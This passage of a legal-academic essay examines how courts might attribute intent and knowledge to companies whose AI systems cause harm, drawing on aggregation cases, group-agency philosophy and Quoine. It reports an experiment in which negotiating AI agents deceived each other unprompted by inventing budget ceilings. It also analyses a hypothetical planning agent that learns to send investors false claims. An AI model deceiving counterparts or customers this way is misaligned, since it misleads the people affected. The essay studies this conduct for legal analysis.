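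They then separate two questions that people often confuse. The first is about status, and they answer that software is not a legal person with rights and duties. The second is about attribution, meaning whether the software's conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose and who is then responsible for it. They would decide this by five factors: how much the system chooses without human control, whether it persists towards a goal, whether it leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. The humans and companies behind the software bear the consequences.

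Gervais and Nay reject the objection that software whose behaviour counts as intentional is a legal person in all but name. They reply that attribution is decided separately for each legal doctrine, so a finding for the purposes of tort (the law of civil wrongs) implies nothing about criminal guilt. Such a finding also gives the software no right to own property or sue, and the company remains the defendant.

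They support the factors with two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a working server in a test environment with missing components, permission errors and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials it often changed its method but never its goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached agreement, and they regularly misled each other without being told to, for example by inventing budget ceilings. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. Still, the bluffing is directly relevant to a company whose software persuades people to invest.

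Persistence is good evidence that a system is organized around a goal, but much weaker evidence of knowledge. The negotiating agents' instructions contained no budget ceiling, so when one of them claimed to have a ceiling, it at least had information showing that the claim was false. But an agent that learns which sentences win customers may have no information about whether they are true. The argument from contract has a similar limit. A company that sets software to make contracts plainly intends to make them, but a company that sets software to win investors does not necessarily intend to deceive them.

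Gervais and Nay would not attribute criminal intent to software, because punishment makes sense only for something that can be blamed. They look instead to the people who deployed it, who may have been reckless if they released it without adequate safeguards, or wilfully blind if they deliberately avoided testing it. They also suggest new offences of creating an unjustifiable danger by deploying AI, which would not require proof that anybody intended a particular harm. The "phantom agent" can therefore make a company responsible in contract and much of tort for what its software does, but in criminal law the prosecutor still has to look for a human state of mind.

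### The software's design as evidence of human fault

Mukherjee and Chang agree that software cannot have a guilty mind, but they think its design can help to prove somebody else's. They call their method "operational agency". It is a way of organizing evidence after harm has happened, and it uses three features of the system as proxies for the parts of human fault:

| Feature of the system | Stands in for | Where to look |
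|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The reward function or other objective the system was built to maximize |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | Training data, risk scores and logged warnings |
| Safety architecture | The standard of care | Filters, testing and human checks, compared with feasible alternatives |

The argument depends on people having chosen these features. An objective is a kind of company policy written in code, so an objective of getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. The objective "maximize user engagement at all costs" would be evidence only of recklessness or negligence. If a system's logs contained a prediction of a harm, the developer can hardly call that harm unforeseeable.

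For cases with many participants, the analyst draws a graph in which each person, company and AI system is a node, and an arrow shows that one node influenced another. The analyst labels each arrow with what happened, such as a prompt or a design choice, and weights it as heavy, moderate or light according to the three features. AI systems appear in the graph but bear no liability. Their links carry blame from the people who designed or used them.

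One of the case studies is the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. American law prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices, and a claimant usually has to prove a "meeting of the minds". According to the government's 2024 complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their leases and occupancy, which its software combined to recommend a rent for each unit. An agreement is hard to prove when the landlords may have dealt only with RealPage and the prices came from software.

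In the graph, RealPage and the landlords are legal persons and the pricing software is an AI system. Mukherjee and Chang give heavy weight to the central arrow, which runs from RealPage to its software. On goal-directedness, they cite the allegation that the system replaced competition with coordination. On foresight, the system relied on the kind of information that competitors may not lawfully share, which suggests that RealPage understood what it was doing. On safety, the complaint alleges that the design discouraged independent pricing, because landlords had to justify departing from a recommendation and "pricing advisors" took up disagreements. Mukherjee and Chang therefore conclude that the agreement lies in the landlords' decision to hand their pricing to a common system built to coordinate it.

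A federal court has let private claims over apartment rents go forward on a similar theory. Dozens of landlords agreed to settlements totaling about $142 million, which received preliminary approval in October 2025. Neither the ruling nor the settlements prove the allegations. The case suits the method unusually well because people at the landlords chose to supply the data and adopt the software's prices. The graph shows what those choices amounted to, and there was no need to use it to infer a choice that nobody made.

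Mukherjee and Chang present the weights as qualitative judgments for a judge or jury to make on the evidence, so two careful people could weight the same arrow differently. A heavy arrow from a company to its software also does not establish the company's state of mind. The evidence they would attach to a company's node includes its policies, its employees' "collective knowledge" and facts supporting vicarious liability, but they still need an existing legal rule to derive the company's intent from that evidence. They accept that their method does not assign fault when harm came from behaviour that a reasonable developer could not have predicted and that did not result from weak safeguards.

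### What *Mobley v Workday* has decided

In the best-known American case on AI and agency, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. He claimed in a federal court in California that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Federal employment discrimination laws apply mainly to employers, and Workday was not the employer.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency" but allowed the case to continue on the theory that it was an "agent" of the employers. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She gave heavy weight to the degree of automation and the decision-making authority of Workday's AI.

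Commentators could easily read too much into this ruling. The agent was Workday itself, a legal person, rather than its software. The ruling also differs from respondeat superior, which makes an employer liable for its agent's wrong, because it allows applicants to sue the agent directly under laws written for employers.

The court also did not find that anybody intended to discriminate. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the case went forward on claims of disparate impact. Those claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification, and they do not require proof of a discriminatory purpose. *Mobley* therefore offers little guidance on how a company could acquire intent from its software. Petrin notes that the court did not object to an AI system making the decisions,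 only to the process and results that the applicants alleged. He cautions that its reasoning depends on discrimination statutes and may not extend beyond them.

Later rulings have mostly helped the applicants. In May 2025 the judge conditionally certified a collective action for age discrimination. The alleged common policy was using Workday's recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. In March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees, but dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, with permission to amend (HR Dive covered the order). The amended California claims survived in June because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California. She also refused to let Workday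 appeal immediately on the age claims, in the latest ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reported on 6 July 2026. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

A May 2026 ruling on evidence may matter more for proving a state of mind. A magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Operational agency depends on claimants obtaining such records, but a company may be able to keep its most revealing test results out of court by having its lawyers run the tests.

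### The proposals applied to the investor messages

The investment company's three AI systems would probably all count as employed algorithms under Diamantis's test. The company decides what they do and can switch them off, and it gains investors from their work. If a vendor ran them, the company's control would be easier to dispute.

If three human employees with the same information replaced the software agents, the planner would pick whatever messages win sign-ups, without ever being told whether they are true. The checker would record false claims in a log that nobody opens, and would send no messages. Neither would clearly have made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, as section 89 requires. The drafter is the most promising candidate for meeting that requirement, because a person who wrote without any basis that a fund had never lost money would usually realize that this might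 be false. Whether a court could say the same of the drafting agent depends on how far the court is willing to imagine a human in the software's place.

Under Gervais and Nay's five factors, there is a strong case in civil law for treating the messages as intentional. The software selects messages without review and pursues sign-ups persistently, investors rely on what it tells them, and finance is one of the fields Gervais and Nay call high-risk. Opacity counts for less because the scoring rule is known and the checking model left a log. The company could hardly disown promises that its system made to investors. For the crime, however, Gervais and Nay would ask what the people who deployed the system realized. Their negotiation experiment would help the prosecution show that deceptive sales talk is a known risk, but not that the sales director had heard of that risk.

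A graph of the case might look like this, leaving out the links between one AI system and another:

| Link | What happened | Likely weight |
|---|---|---|
| Company to planning agent | It scored messages by sign-ups and ignored their truth | Heavy |
| Company to checking model | It ran a check and left the results unopened | Heavy |
| Sales director to planning agent | She had a sign-up target and knew messages went out unread | Moderate |
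| Approving clerk to investors | The clerk approved batches without reading them | Light |

The graph is good evidence of what the company was trying to do. The company's system existed to win investors, which is the purpose section 89 requires. The graph is much weaker evidence that the company knew the statements were false or saw a risk that they were. Mukherjee and Chang would treat the company as having constructive knowledge of what its tools had recorded, meaning that it should have known, but section 89 requires actual knowledge or awareness of a risk. They also suggest that ignoring a machine's warnings can be wilful blindness, but here nobody suspected what the log contained.

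Ordinary respondeat superior could do more than any of the proposals to make the company liable if the engineer foresaw the problem. If he realized that scoring the planning agent on sign-ups alone might reward false claims, and kept the system running anyway, he may have been reckless, and he was doing his job for the company's benefit. His junior rank would probably protect the company from liability in England, but not under the American rule.

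The prosecution would still have to show that the engineer made the statements. American law has a doctrine for people who commit crimes through an innocent intermediary, such as a child sent to collect stolen goods, and Mukherjee and Chang think AI fits it perfectly. But the federal version covers a person who "willfully" causes the crime, so it might not cover an engineer who only suspected that false messages might go out. If the risk never occurred to him, he was not reckless, and treating the planning agent as his colleague does not create any recklessness to attribute to the company.

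## Aggregation: adding together what different people know

Identification and respondeat superior both require one guilty person, so they fail when each employee knows only some of the facts. Under aggregation, a court combines what different people know and treats the company as knowing all of it. American lawyers also call this collective knowledge. A famous American precedent supports the idea, but most later American courts have resisted it, and English and Australian judges have been at least as sceptical.

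### The Bank of New England

In the 1980s, American banks had 15 days to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government. A bank that wilfully failed to file a report committed a felony if the failure was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

James McDonough was a regular customer at one branch of the Bank of New England. Thirty-one times between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each made out to cash for less than $10,000. Each time, the teller gave him a single sum of more than $10,000 in return. The bank recorded each cheque separately and reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

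Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, but the jury convicted only the bank. Writing for the federal appeal court for the First Circuit, Bownes (1987) upheld the convictions in *United States of America v. Bank of New England, N.A*. He readily found that the withdrawals were reportable, because the regulations defined a transaction as a physical transfer of currency and McDonough had received each sum in one transfer. The harder question was whether the bank knew of its duty and wilfully disregarded it.

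The trial judge had given the jury two ways to find that the bank knew of the reporting requirement. If any employee knew through the job that a withdrawal by several cheques required a report, the bank knew it too. The jury could also add up what different employees knew. If employee A knew one part of the requirement, B another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all". Her example concerned knowledge of the legal duty, not of what McDonough was doing.

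The bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". Bownes answered that large companies divide knowledge and duties into small parts, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of those parts. A company could not plead innocence by arguing that no single employee had held all the information and understood what it meant.

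The prosecution hardly needed this reasoning. Orlandella and Murphy knew both how McDonough made his withdrawals and that the bank had to file reports. A teller, Simona Wong, testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable and had learned this from Murphy. In May 1983 the bank had instructed every branch manager and head teller, in an internal memo, to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. The branch manual contained a similar instruction, and an auditor had discussed the duty with both head tellers.

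Wilfulness was a separate element, and the trial judge did not tell the jury to find it by adding together what different employees knew. The jury could find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". To decide the second, she told the jury to consider how the bank had informed its staff of the law, checked their compliance and responded to warnings. Wong testified that Murphy had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other staff guessed that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected him of splitting the cheques to avoid the rule. On 7 August 1984 investigators told the branch that his transactions were reportable. The bank still had about a week to report his withdrawal of 31 July but did not do so.

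These facts make the case a weaker precedent for aggregation than its language suggests. Hagemann and Grinstein argued in a 1997 article that it was really about wilful blindness. The evidence supports their reading better than Bownes's words do, because he approved collective knowledge for corporate crime in general. But the jury acquitted both head tellers of helping the bank to break the law, so it may have convicted the bank for indifference without deciding that any one employee was guilty.

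### Why intent does not add up

Suppose one teller knows that a customer withdrew $6,000 at noon, and another knows that he withdrew $5,000 ten minutes later. Anyone told both facts could work out that he withdrew $11,000. Purposes do not combine in this way. If one employee wants more customers and another knows that a brochure is wrong, adding the two together does not create an intent to deceive customers.

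When a court adds together what different people in a company know, it must also treat the company as having drawn the conclusion those facts support. With the two withdrawals, this takes only simple arithmetic. But concluding that a supplier is probably dishonest takes judgment, and a court that attributes that conclusion to the company is attributing a judgment that nobody there made.

In *Saba v Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1996), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that a company may be liable for its employees' negligence, but that several negligent acts do not combine into a wrongful corporate intent. In a 2009 case against Philip Morris, the same court doubted that a company's intent to defraud could be inferred from a conflict between its public statements and the combined knowledge of its employees.

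Tatel (2010), in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*, went further for the same court and rejected adding together what different people knew, at least under the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who knowingly make false claims for government money. Science Applications advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on possible rules for recycling radioactive material, and had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose. It also worked for companies involved in cleaning up a federal nuclear site in Tennessee, from which some of the recycled material was to be sold. The jury found that Science Applications had knowingly presented 60 false claims for payment. It awarded $78 for the breach of contract, which did not require a guilty mind, while the judgment with tripled damages and penalties came to about $6.5 million.

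The trial judge had told the jury to treat everything the employees knew as "one collective pool of information". Tatel objected that this let a jury find the company liable even if no individual knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The Act defines "knowingly" as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth, a definition Congress chose to avoid punishing honest mistakes or ordinary negligence. The court ordered a new trial, although it thought the evidence would have allowed a jury to find that individual employees knew enough.

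Tatel gave two reasons for not following *Bank of New England*. He said that the wrongful intent there had depended on specific employees, but that is hard to reconcile with an instruction that let the jury rely on organizational indifference. He argued more persuasively that the False Claims Act already addresses Bownes's worry that companies would escape liability by dividing up what they knew. If a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the structure may help to show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, so a court can examine why the company did not know without treating it as if it did.

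### Whose mind counts when a company misleads investors

A similar dispute arises in American securities law. Investors who sue a company for fraud under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act must prove "scienter", meaning an intent to deceive or, according to the appeal courts, some form of recklessness. Dozens of people may work on a company's annual report, and the courts disagree about whose scienter counts.

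In a case against Apple, the Ninth Circuit held that investors alleging corporate fraud must prove that the officer who made the false statement had the guilty mind. It is not enough that a different officer knew the statement was false.

The Seventh Circuit was more flexible in *Makor Issues & Rights v Tellabs* (2008), in which investors claimed that a maker of network equipment had misled them about demand for its products. Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. A court could infer corporate scienter without knowing who was responsible, because officials who knew the truth would surely have approved so dramatic an announcement. This is sometimes called collective scienter, but Posner was inferring that there was a guilty person the investors could not yet name, rather than combining what several innocent people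 knew.

*In re Omnicare* (2014), a Sixth Circuit decision, lists the people whose state of mind counts. They include whoever made the company's statement and anyone who authorized, prepared, reviewed or supplied information for it. Directors and senior managers also count if they ratified or tolerated the statement afterwards, or recklessly disregarded it. This is wider than the Ninth Circuit's rule, but it still excludes employees who had nothing to do with the statement. In *Jackson v Abernathy* (2020), the Second Circuit likewise rejected a claim over surgical gowns. Some employees allegedly knew that the gowns had failed tests, but the investors had not connected that knowledge to the people responsible for the company's statements.

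A Texas jury received a strict version of the rule in 2026, in a case about Exxon's 2015 annual report. Investors alleged that Exxon and three former officers had misled them about the company's Canadian oil reserves, its prices and costs there, and the value of its gas assets in the Rocky Mountains. According to Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2026), the judge told the jury that a company has the required state of mind only if "a single corporate official" has it. That official must have made, ordered or approved the statement, or supplied information or language for it. After a 14-day trial, the jury found for the defendants on every claim. Goodwin treats the instruction as particularly important to the outcome, but the jury may have thought the statements were accurate. A trial judge's instruction also does not bind other courts.

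### English and Australian refusals

English judges faced this problem long before large companies were common. In *Cornfoot v Fowke* (1840), a prospective tenant asked the owner's agent whether there was anything objectionable about a house, and the agent said no. The owner knew that the house next door was a brothel, but the agent did not. The court found no fraud, because the agent believed his statement and the owner, who knew the truth, had not made it.

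In *Armstrong v Strain* (1951), another case about an owner and an agent, Mr Justice Devlin said that two innocent minds do not add up to a dishonest one. The Court of Appeal upheld his result. Lord Justice Bingham reached a similar conclusion in English criminal law after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its bow doors open in 1987 and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. Several people at the ferry company had made mistakes, but he held that the case against the company could not be made by adding up the cases against each of them.

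The fullest judicial discussion is in the Federal Court of Australia's *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016). Marija Kojic and her husband, experienced property investors, paid about A$436,000 towards land that a longtime business associate was buying through his company. They expected a half share in return. Their manager at the bank, Mr Coombe, knew about the payment and the half share, but not that the bank's mortgage over the land would also secure the associate's other debts. Mr Barnden, who managed the associate's accounts, knew all about the mortgage and knew that the Kojics were proposing to take a half share. The two bankers did not discuss the deal. When the venture failed, the bank sold the land.

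The trial judge combined what the two bankers knew, found that the bank had acted unconscionably, and awarded the Kojics about A$637,000. The appeal court reversed the decision for two independent reasons. First, even the combined knowledge was not enough, because neither banker knew that Mrs Kojic had misunderstood the mortgage. Second, the trial judge should not have combined their knowledge at all.

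Justice Edelman gave four arguments against aggregation. The statute already had a rule for attributing an employee's state of mind to a company, and aggregation went well beyond it. He also found it hard to see how a company that acts only through people could behave unconscionably when none of them did. Aggregation would bring the bank close to strict liability, since there was little it could practically have done differently. Finally, a company sometimes has good reason to keep information apart, for example because it is confidential or could move a market. Justice Besanko agreed with all but the first, on which he had not heard full argument.

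The Kojics had relied on *Krakowski v Eurolynx Properties* (1995), in which a company sold a shop without revealing a side deal that made the tenant's rent look higher than it was. Its solicitors prepared the misleading documents innocently, but two of its agents knew the truth. Australia's highest court found the company liable for deceit. Edelman explained that this was not aggregation, because each of the two agents had all the guilty knowledge. The court had joined one person's statement to another person's knowledge, which the English court refused to do in *Cornfoot*.

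The judges in *Kojic* left some room for exceptions. Chief Justice Allsop thought that a court might combine two people's knowledge if one had a duty and an opportunity to inform the other. Edelman suggested that a company might act unconscionably if it set up procedures so that no individual would ever know enough, or if those who designed the procedures were reckless about serious consequences. He preferred to say that such a company was at fault for failing to pass information on, rather than that it knew everything its people knew between them.

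An older Australian case about an overloaded lorry, which the Kojics also cited, offers a good argument for a limited form of aggregation. Chief Justice Bray imagined an officer who learns one fact and goes on holiday, and a replacement who then learns a second. He thought it a fallacy to say that the company does not know both facts. But his example is persuasive largely because the replacement has taken over the same job and may have a duty to find out what came before. The two bankers in *Kojic* had different jobs and different customers.

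### Can a group hold a view that its members reject?

Devlin's remark assumes that a group's state of mind is nothing more than its members' states of mind. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit dispute this, and their main evidence is a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose three managers must decide whether to withdraw an advertisement. They agree to withdraw it if its main claim is inaccurate and the inaccuracy would matter to investors.

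| | Is the claim inaccurate? | Would it matter to investors? | Withdraw the advertisement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each manager's are consistent. If the committee votes only on the outcome, it keeps an advertisement that a majority thinks is inaccurate, although a majority also thinks an inaccuracy would matter. If it votes on the two reasons and follows the result, it withdraws the advertisement even though Ben and Chloe oppose this. If there were three reasons and each manager rejected a different one, voting this way could lead to a decision that all three managers oppose.

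List and Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules share this defect with majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers to linked questions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, gives all members equal weight, and settles each question by the same method from the votes on that question alone. To be consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members do not share. List and Pettit conclude that an organized group can have beliefs and intentions of its own, which nobody could work out just by counting its members' views on the point.

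Kirk Ludwig, another philosopher, replies that group action needs no group mind. In two books published in 2016 and 2017, he analyses statements about what groups do as statements about individuals. When three people carry a piano upstairs, each helps to bring about the same event, and there is no fourth agent called "the group". They intend to carry it together if each intends to contribute under a shared plan. Institutions are more complicated because an officer can act for people who are not present, but Ludwig explains this by others' acceptance of her role. On this approach, the committee's decision to withdraw the advertisement needs only three people who intend to follow the result of a vote.

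The two views differ less for a court than they seem to. The committee reached its odd conclusion by a procedure, and all three managers knew the result. When facts are scattered, by contrast, no procedure has brought them together and nobody knows what they add up to. List and Pettit's argument shows that a group can adopt a view its members reject, but not that it holds every view its members' knowledge would support. On Ludwig's account, employees who share no plan to deceive have no joint intention to deceive.

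*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares organized groups with AI systems. List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and a capacity to act on both. Firms and some AI systems can meet these conditions, and he suggests that group agency may be a special case of artificial intelligence. He argues that we are provisionally justified in treating a firm as a real agent if we cannot explain its behaviour without doing so. Economists, for example, explain firms' behaviour by assuming that they pursue profit. A random crowd of pedestrians does not qualify, because treating it as an agent would not help explain its behaviour.

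List distinguishes this kind of agency from moral agency, which requires more. In his view, regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have designed them to be moral agents or there is an arrangement to transfer liability.

Even if companies are real agents, his test supports attributing to a company that misleads investors the intention to win new investors, but not knowledge that its messages are false. The intention, which was never in much doubt, helps to explain why the company sends so many messages. The knowledge would explain nothing more, because the company would send the same messages without it.

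### Adding up the investor-messages case

Three people at the investment company know relevant facts. The sales director knows the sign-up target and knows that messages go out unread. The engineer knows that the planning agent's score depends only on sign-ups. The complaints clerk knows that complaints about false claims have risen from 5 to 40 a month. The clerk who approves the messages adds little, because he has not read them. Nobody has opened the checking model's log, so it raises the separate question of whether a company knows what its machines have recorded.

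| Whose knowledge the court combines | What one person who held it all could work out |
|---|---|
| Sales director | A mistake could reach investors without anyone noticing |
| Sales director and engineer | The software also has no incentive to avoid false claims |
| Sales director, engineer and complaints clerk | False claims are probably reaching investors |

Adding together what these people know does not amount to knowing that the messages are false. Complaints are allegations, and the number of complaints might have risen because the company was sending eight times as many messages. Someone could also strongly suspect that some messages are false without knowing which ones.

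This would change if an investor complained about a message claiming that a fund had never lost money, and the fund's manager knew that it lost 8% in 2022. The complaints clerk would know what the message said, and the manager would know the fact that made it false. Together they would know that a specific statement was false, although neither would know this alone. If the software then repeated the claim, a court that followed *Bank of New England* could say that the company knew it was false.

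On the original facts, the prosecution would do better to argue that the company was aware of a risk. A person who knew all three sets of facts would almost certainly see a risk of false statements, and would find it hard to justify sending more messages unread. But recklessness under *R v G* requires actual awareness of the risk. The combined facts give good grounds for inferring the risk, but nobody put them together, so a court would have to attribute both the facts and the inference to the company. Bownes's reasoning would probably allow this, since he thought a company should answer for failing to act on what its employees collectively knew. An English court would almost certainly refuse, and would treat the combined facts as evidence of negligence at most.

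The American securities cases would not help much either. Under the *Omnicare* list, the approving clerk counts because he approved the statements, but he knew nothing about their accuracy. The complaints clerk had grounds for suspicion but played no part in the messages.

*Krakowski* could matter if one person knew the whole truth, such as the head of compliance who learns of the false messages and says nothing while the sales director innocently carries on. The senior manager test does not allow a court to combine his knowledge with her conduct, but an Australian court hearing a civil claim for deceit might combine them if it accepted that the company made the statements.

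### Punishing poor communication

The Bank of New England objected that aggregation turns bad communication into guilt. *Kojic* shows why this objection has force. When the judges asked what the bank in that case should have done differently, the Kojics' lawyer said it should have had one officer handle the whole transaction. But both customers already had managers who knew their affairs, and neither manager had a duty to inform the other. To be safe from aggregation, a company would have to ask all its staff what they knew before it said anything in public.

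Defenders of aggregation reply that a company chooses its own structure and profits from it. If divided knowledge were a complete defence, companies would have a reason to keep it divided. The company law scholar Paul Davies describes aggregation as a way to press companies to pass information to the people who need it.

This reply works best where the law requires the company itself to gather and report information. A bank that must report large withdrawals has to make sure its tellers know and apply the rule, so poor communication is close to the wrong the law is meant to prevent. Fraud is different, because a conviction labels the company dishonest. Much can depend on that label. In *Science Applications*, the same conflicts of interest cost the company $78 as a breach of contract and about $6.5 million as knowing falsehoods.

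Limiting aggregation to people who had a duty to share information would answer part of the objection. It would protect the bank in *Kojic*, but perhaps not the investment company, where somebody should probably have told the complaints clerk to report a sharp rise in complaints. But if the company had no such procedure because nobody thought of it, the company was careless, and calling that carelessness knowledge overstates its fault. A legislature can punish carelessness as negligence. Australia, for example, lets courts combine the conduct of several employees to prove it. If a manager had instead ordered the clerk to keep complaints from the sales team because they might slow the campaign, that manager might have been wilfully blind, and the prosecution could rely on the order itself without aggregation.

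## Whether information held in AI systems is the company's knowledge

The most damaging fact in the investor-messages case is that 12 of 100 sampled messages contained false claims, but it is recorded only in the checking model's unopened log. Aggregation does not help a prosecutor attribute that fact to the company. The prosecutor must argue that a company can know something that only its software has recorded.

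### From storage to understanding

Suppose a customer emails her car insurer to say that she has started driving a taxi. The insurer stores the information when the email reaches its server. The information is retrievable if an employee would find the email by searching for her name. A pricing model might process the email and raise her premium without any employee having seen it. Or a clerk might read the email and understand it.

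Only the clerk clearly has actual knowledge, though wilful blindness would often count as actual knowledge too. Constructive knowledge is wider, because it covers any fact that a reasonable person in the same position would have known.

| What has happened to the email | Actual knowledge? | Constructive knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| It is on the server | No | Only if a reasonable insurer would have found it |
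| Staff could find it in seconds | No, unless someone suspected what was in it and avoided looking | Likely, if they had a reason to look |
| A model has acted on it | Unsettled | Likely |
| A clerk has read it | Yes, if the clerk's knowledge counts as the insurer's | Not needed |

Constructive knowledge is enough for some civil claims but not for section 89. A prosecutor can still use the facts that show constructive knowledge as evidence of actual knowledge. The Singapore Court of Appeal explained in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) that a judge may consider what a reasonable person would have known when deciding what a particular person did know.

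### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

*Quoine* arose from trades that computer programs made overnight with nobody monitoring them. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 used software to trade on it. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders. Over the next six days those orders ran out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

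By then B2C2 was offering the best price. Its software needed a price to calculate from even when the market was empty, so its programmer had set a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 was selling at about 250 times the market price. In 13 trades it received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

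Quoine argued in its defence that its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party had only constructive knowledge but behaved unconscionably. Under both rules the court had to decide what B2C2 knew, but nobody there found out about the trades until the morning.

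Four of the five judges relied on the state of mind of the programmer, Maxime Boonen, who was also a director of B2C2. The trial judge had asked what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The majority also considered what he knew up to the moment of the contract, because a programmer, or anyone else running the software, might discover a mistake later and leave the program running to profit from it. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit this. They found that he did not, and B2C2 won its contract claim. Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought a trade at that price was unlikely.

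Lord Mance dissented. He thought the majority's question almost impossible to answer in Quoine's favour, since Boonen would have needed to foresee these trades or believe that every trade at his price must be an error. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. The answer was easy, because at 6.15 the next morning B2C2 had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept the risk of every obvious malfunction.

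The majority found it artificial to imagine human traders when both sides had chosen to trade by software, with no right to review the results. They treated the email as evidence only of what Boonen thought afterwards. Lord Mance's approach seems fairer to the customers, but it attributes to B2C2 knowledge that nobody there had at the time. That is easier to accept when the company only has to return a windfall. It would be much harder to accept in a criminal case because, as Lord Mance explained in his comparison with the criminal law of dishonesty, a court must first find out what the defendant actually knew and only then judge the conduct by an objective standard.

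*Quoine* is also a limited authority on corporate knowledge for two other reasons. The majority thought the customers had misunderstood how the exchange would work rather than the terms of the trades, so the main defence would probably have failed whatever Boonen knew. Boonen was also a director, so the court did not need to decide whether a junior programmer's knowledge would count as the company's.

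### When the program learns

The majority relied on the programmer because B2C2's program was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input, and it could not develop its own responses. Boonen had entered the figure of 10 bitcoin himself, so the court could trace the trades back to his decision and ask why he had made it.

A court cannot work backwards in the same way from a false claim about a fund to the engineer who built the planning agent. He made the agent's score depend on sign-ups, and the system arrived at the claims by learning which messages led to sign-ups. The trial judge in *Quoine* anticipated this difficulty and expected the law to develop for AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

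The majority's method works when a person has chosen the system's response, or at least the rule that produces it. Whether the output is consistent matters less, because a developer can set a language model to always give the same answer to the same question without knowing what that answer will be.

Part of the Singapore Court of Appeal's reasoning remains useful for systems that learn. The court thought a programmer need not have foreseen the exact mistake if he knew of the type of mistake and designed the program to exploit it. An engineer who knew that rewarding a system for sign-ups would lead it to make false claims, and wanted the sign-ups anyway, would be in a similar position even if he could not predict any single message.

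The period the majority chose also matters more. A system that changes every week may do things in June that nobody could have expected in January, so the best evidence will often be what its operators learned while it was running. But if they never looked, they had no actual knowledge under the majority's approach.

### Extending the company's mind to its software

Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, would fill this gap by treating some software as part of the company's mind. Together with his shorter account, *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, the article makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

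1. Many serious corporate wrongs require intent or knowledge, such as a purpose to discriminate or knowledge of inside information.
2. The law finds a company's intent and knowledge in its employees.
3. Software is not an employee and has no state of mind of its own. Software that teaches itself can also cause harm when every human involved is innocent.
4. A company that replaces staff with software can therefore escape liability, even if its behaviour looks just as deliberate from outside. This gives it a reason to automate before the software is safe.
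5. A mind includes any system that sufficiently assists its thinking, for example by helping it to remember or decide.
6. The law should therefore sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

The fifth premise is the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, just as someone with a good memory would. They counted the notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it, trusts what he finds, and at some point accepted each entry as true.

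Diamantis's main condition for companies is that the software fulfils an employee's role. When it does, he argues, the law should give the company the same state of mind as one that behaved in the same way through employees. He calls this parity, and it does not require anyone to believe that software has a mind. His later proposal about "employed algorithms" deals mainly with conduct.

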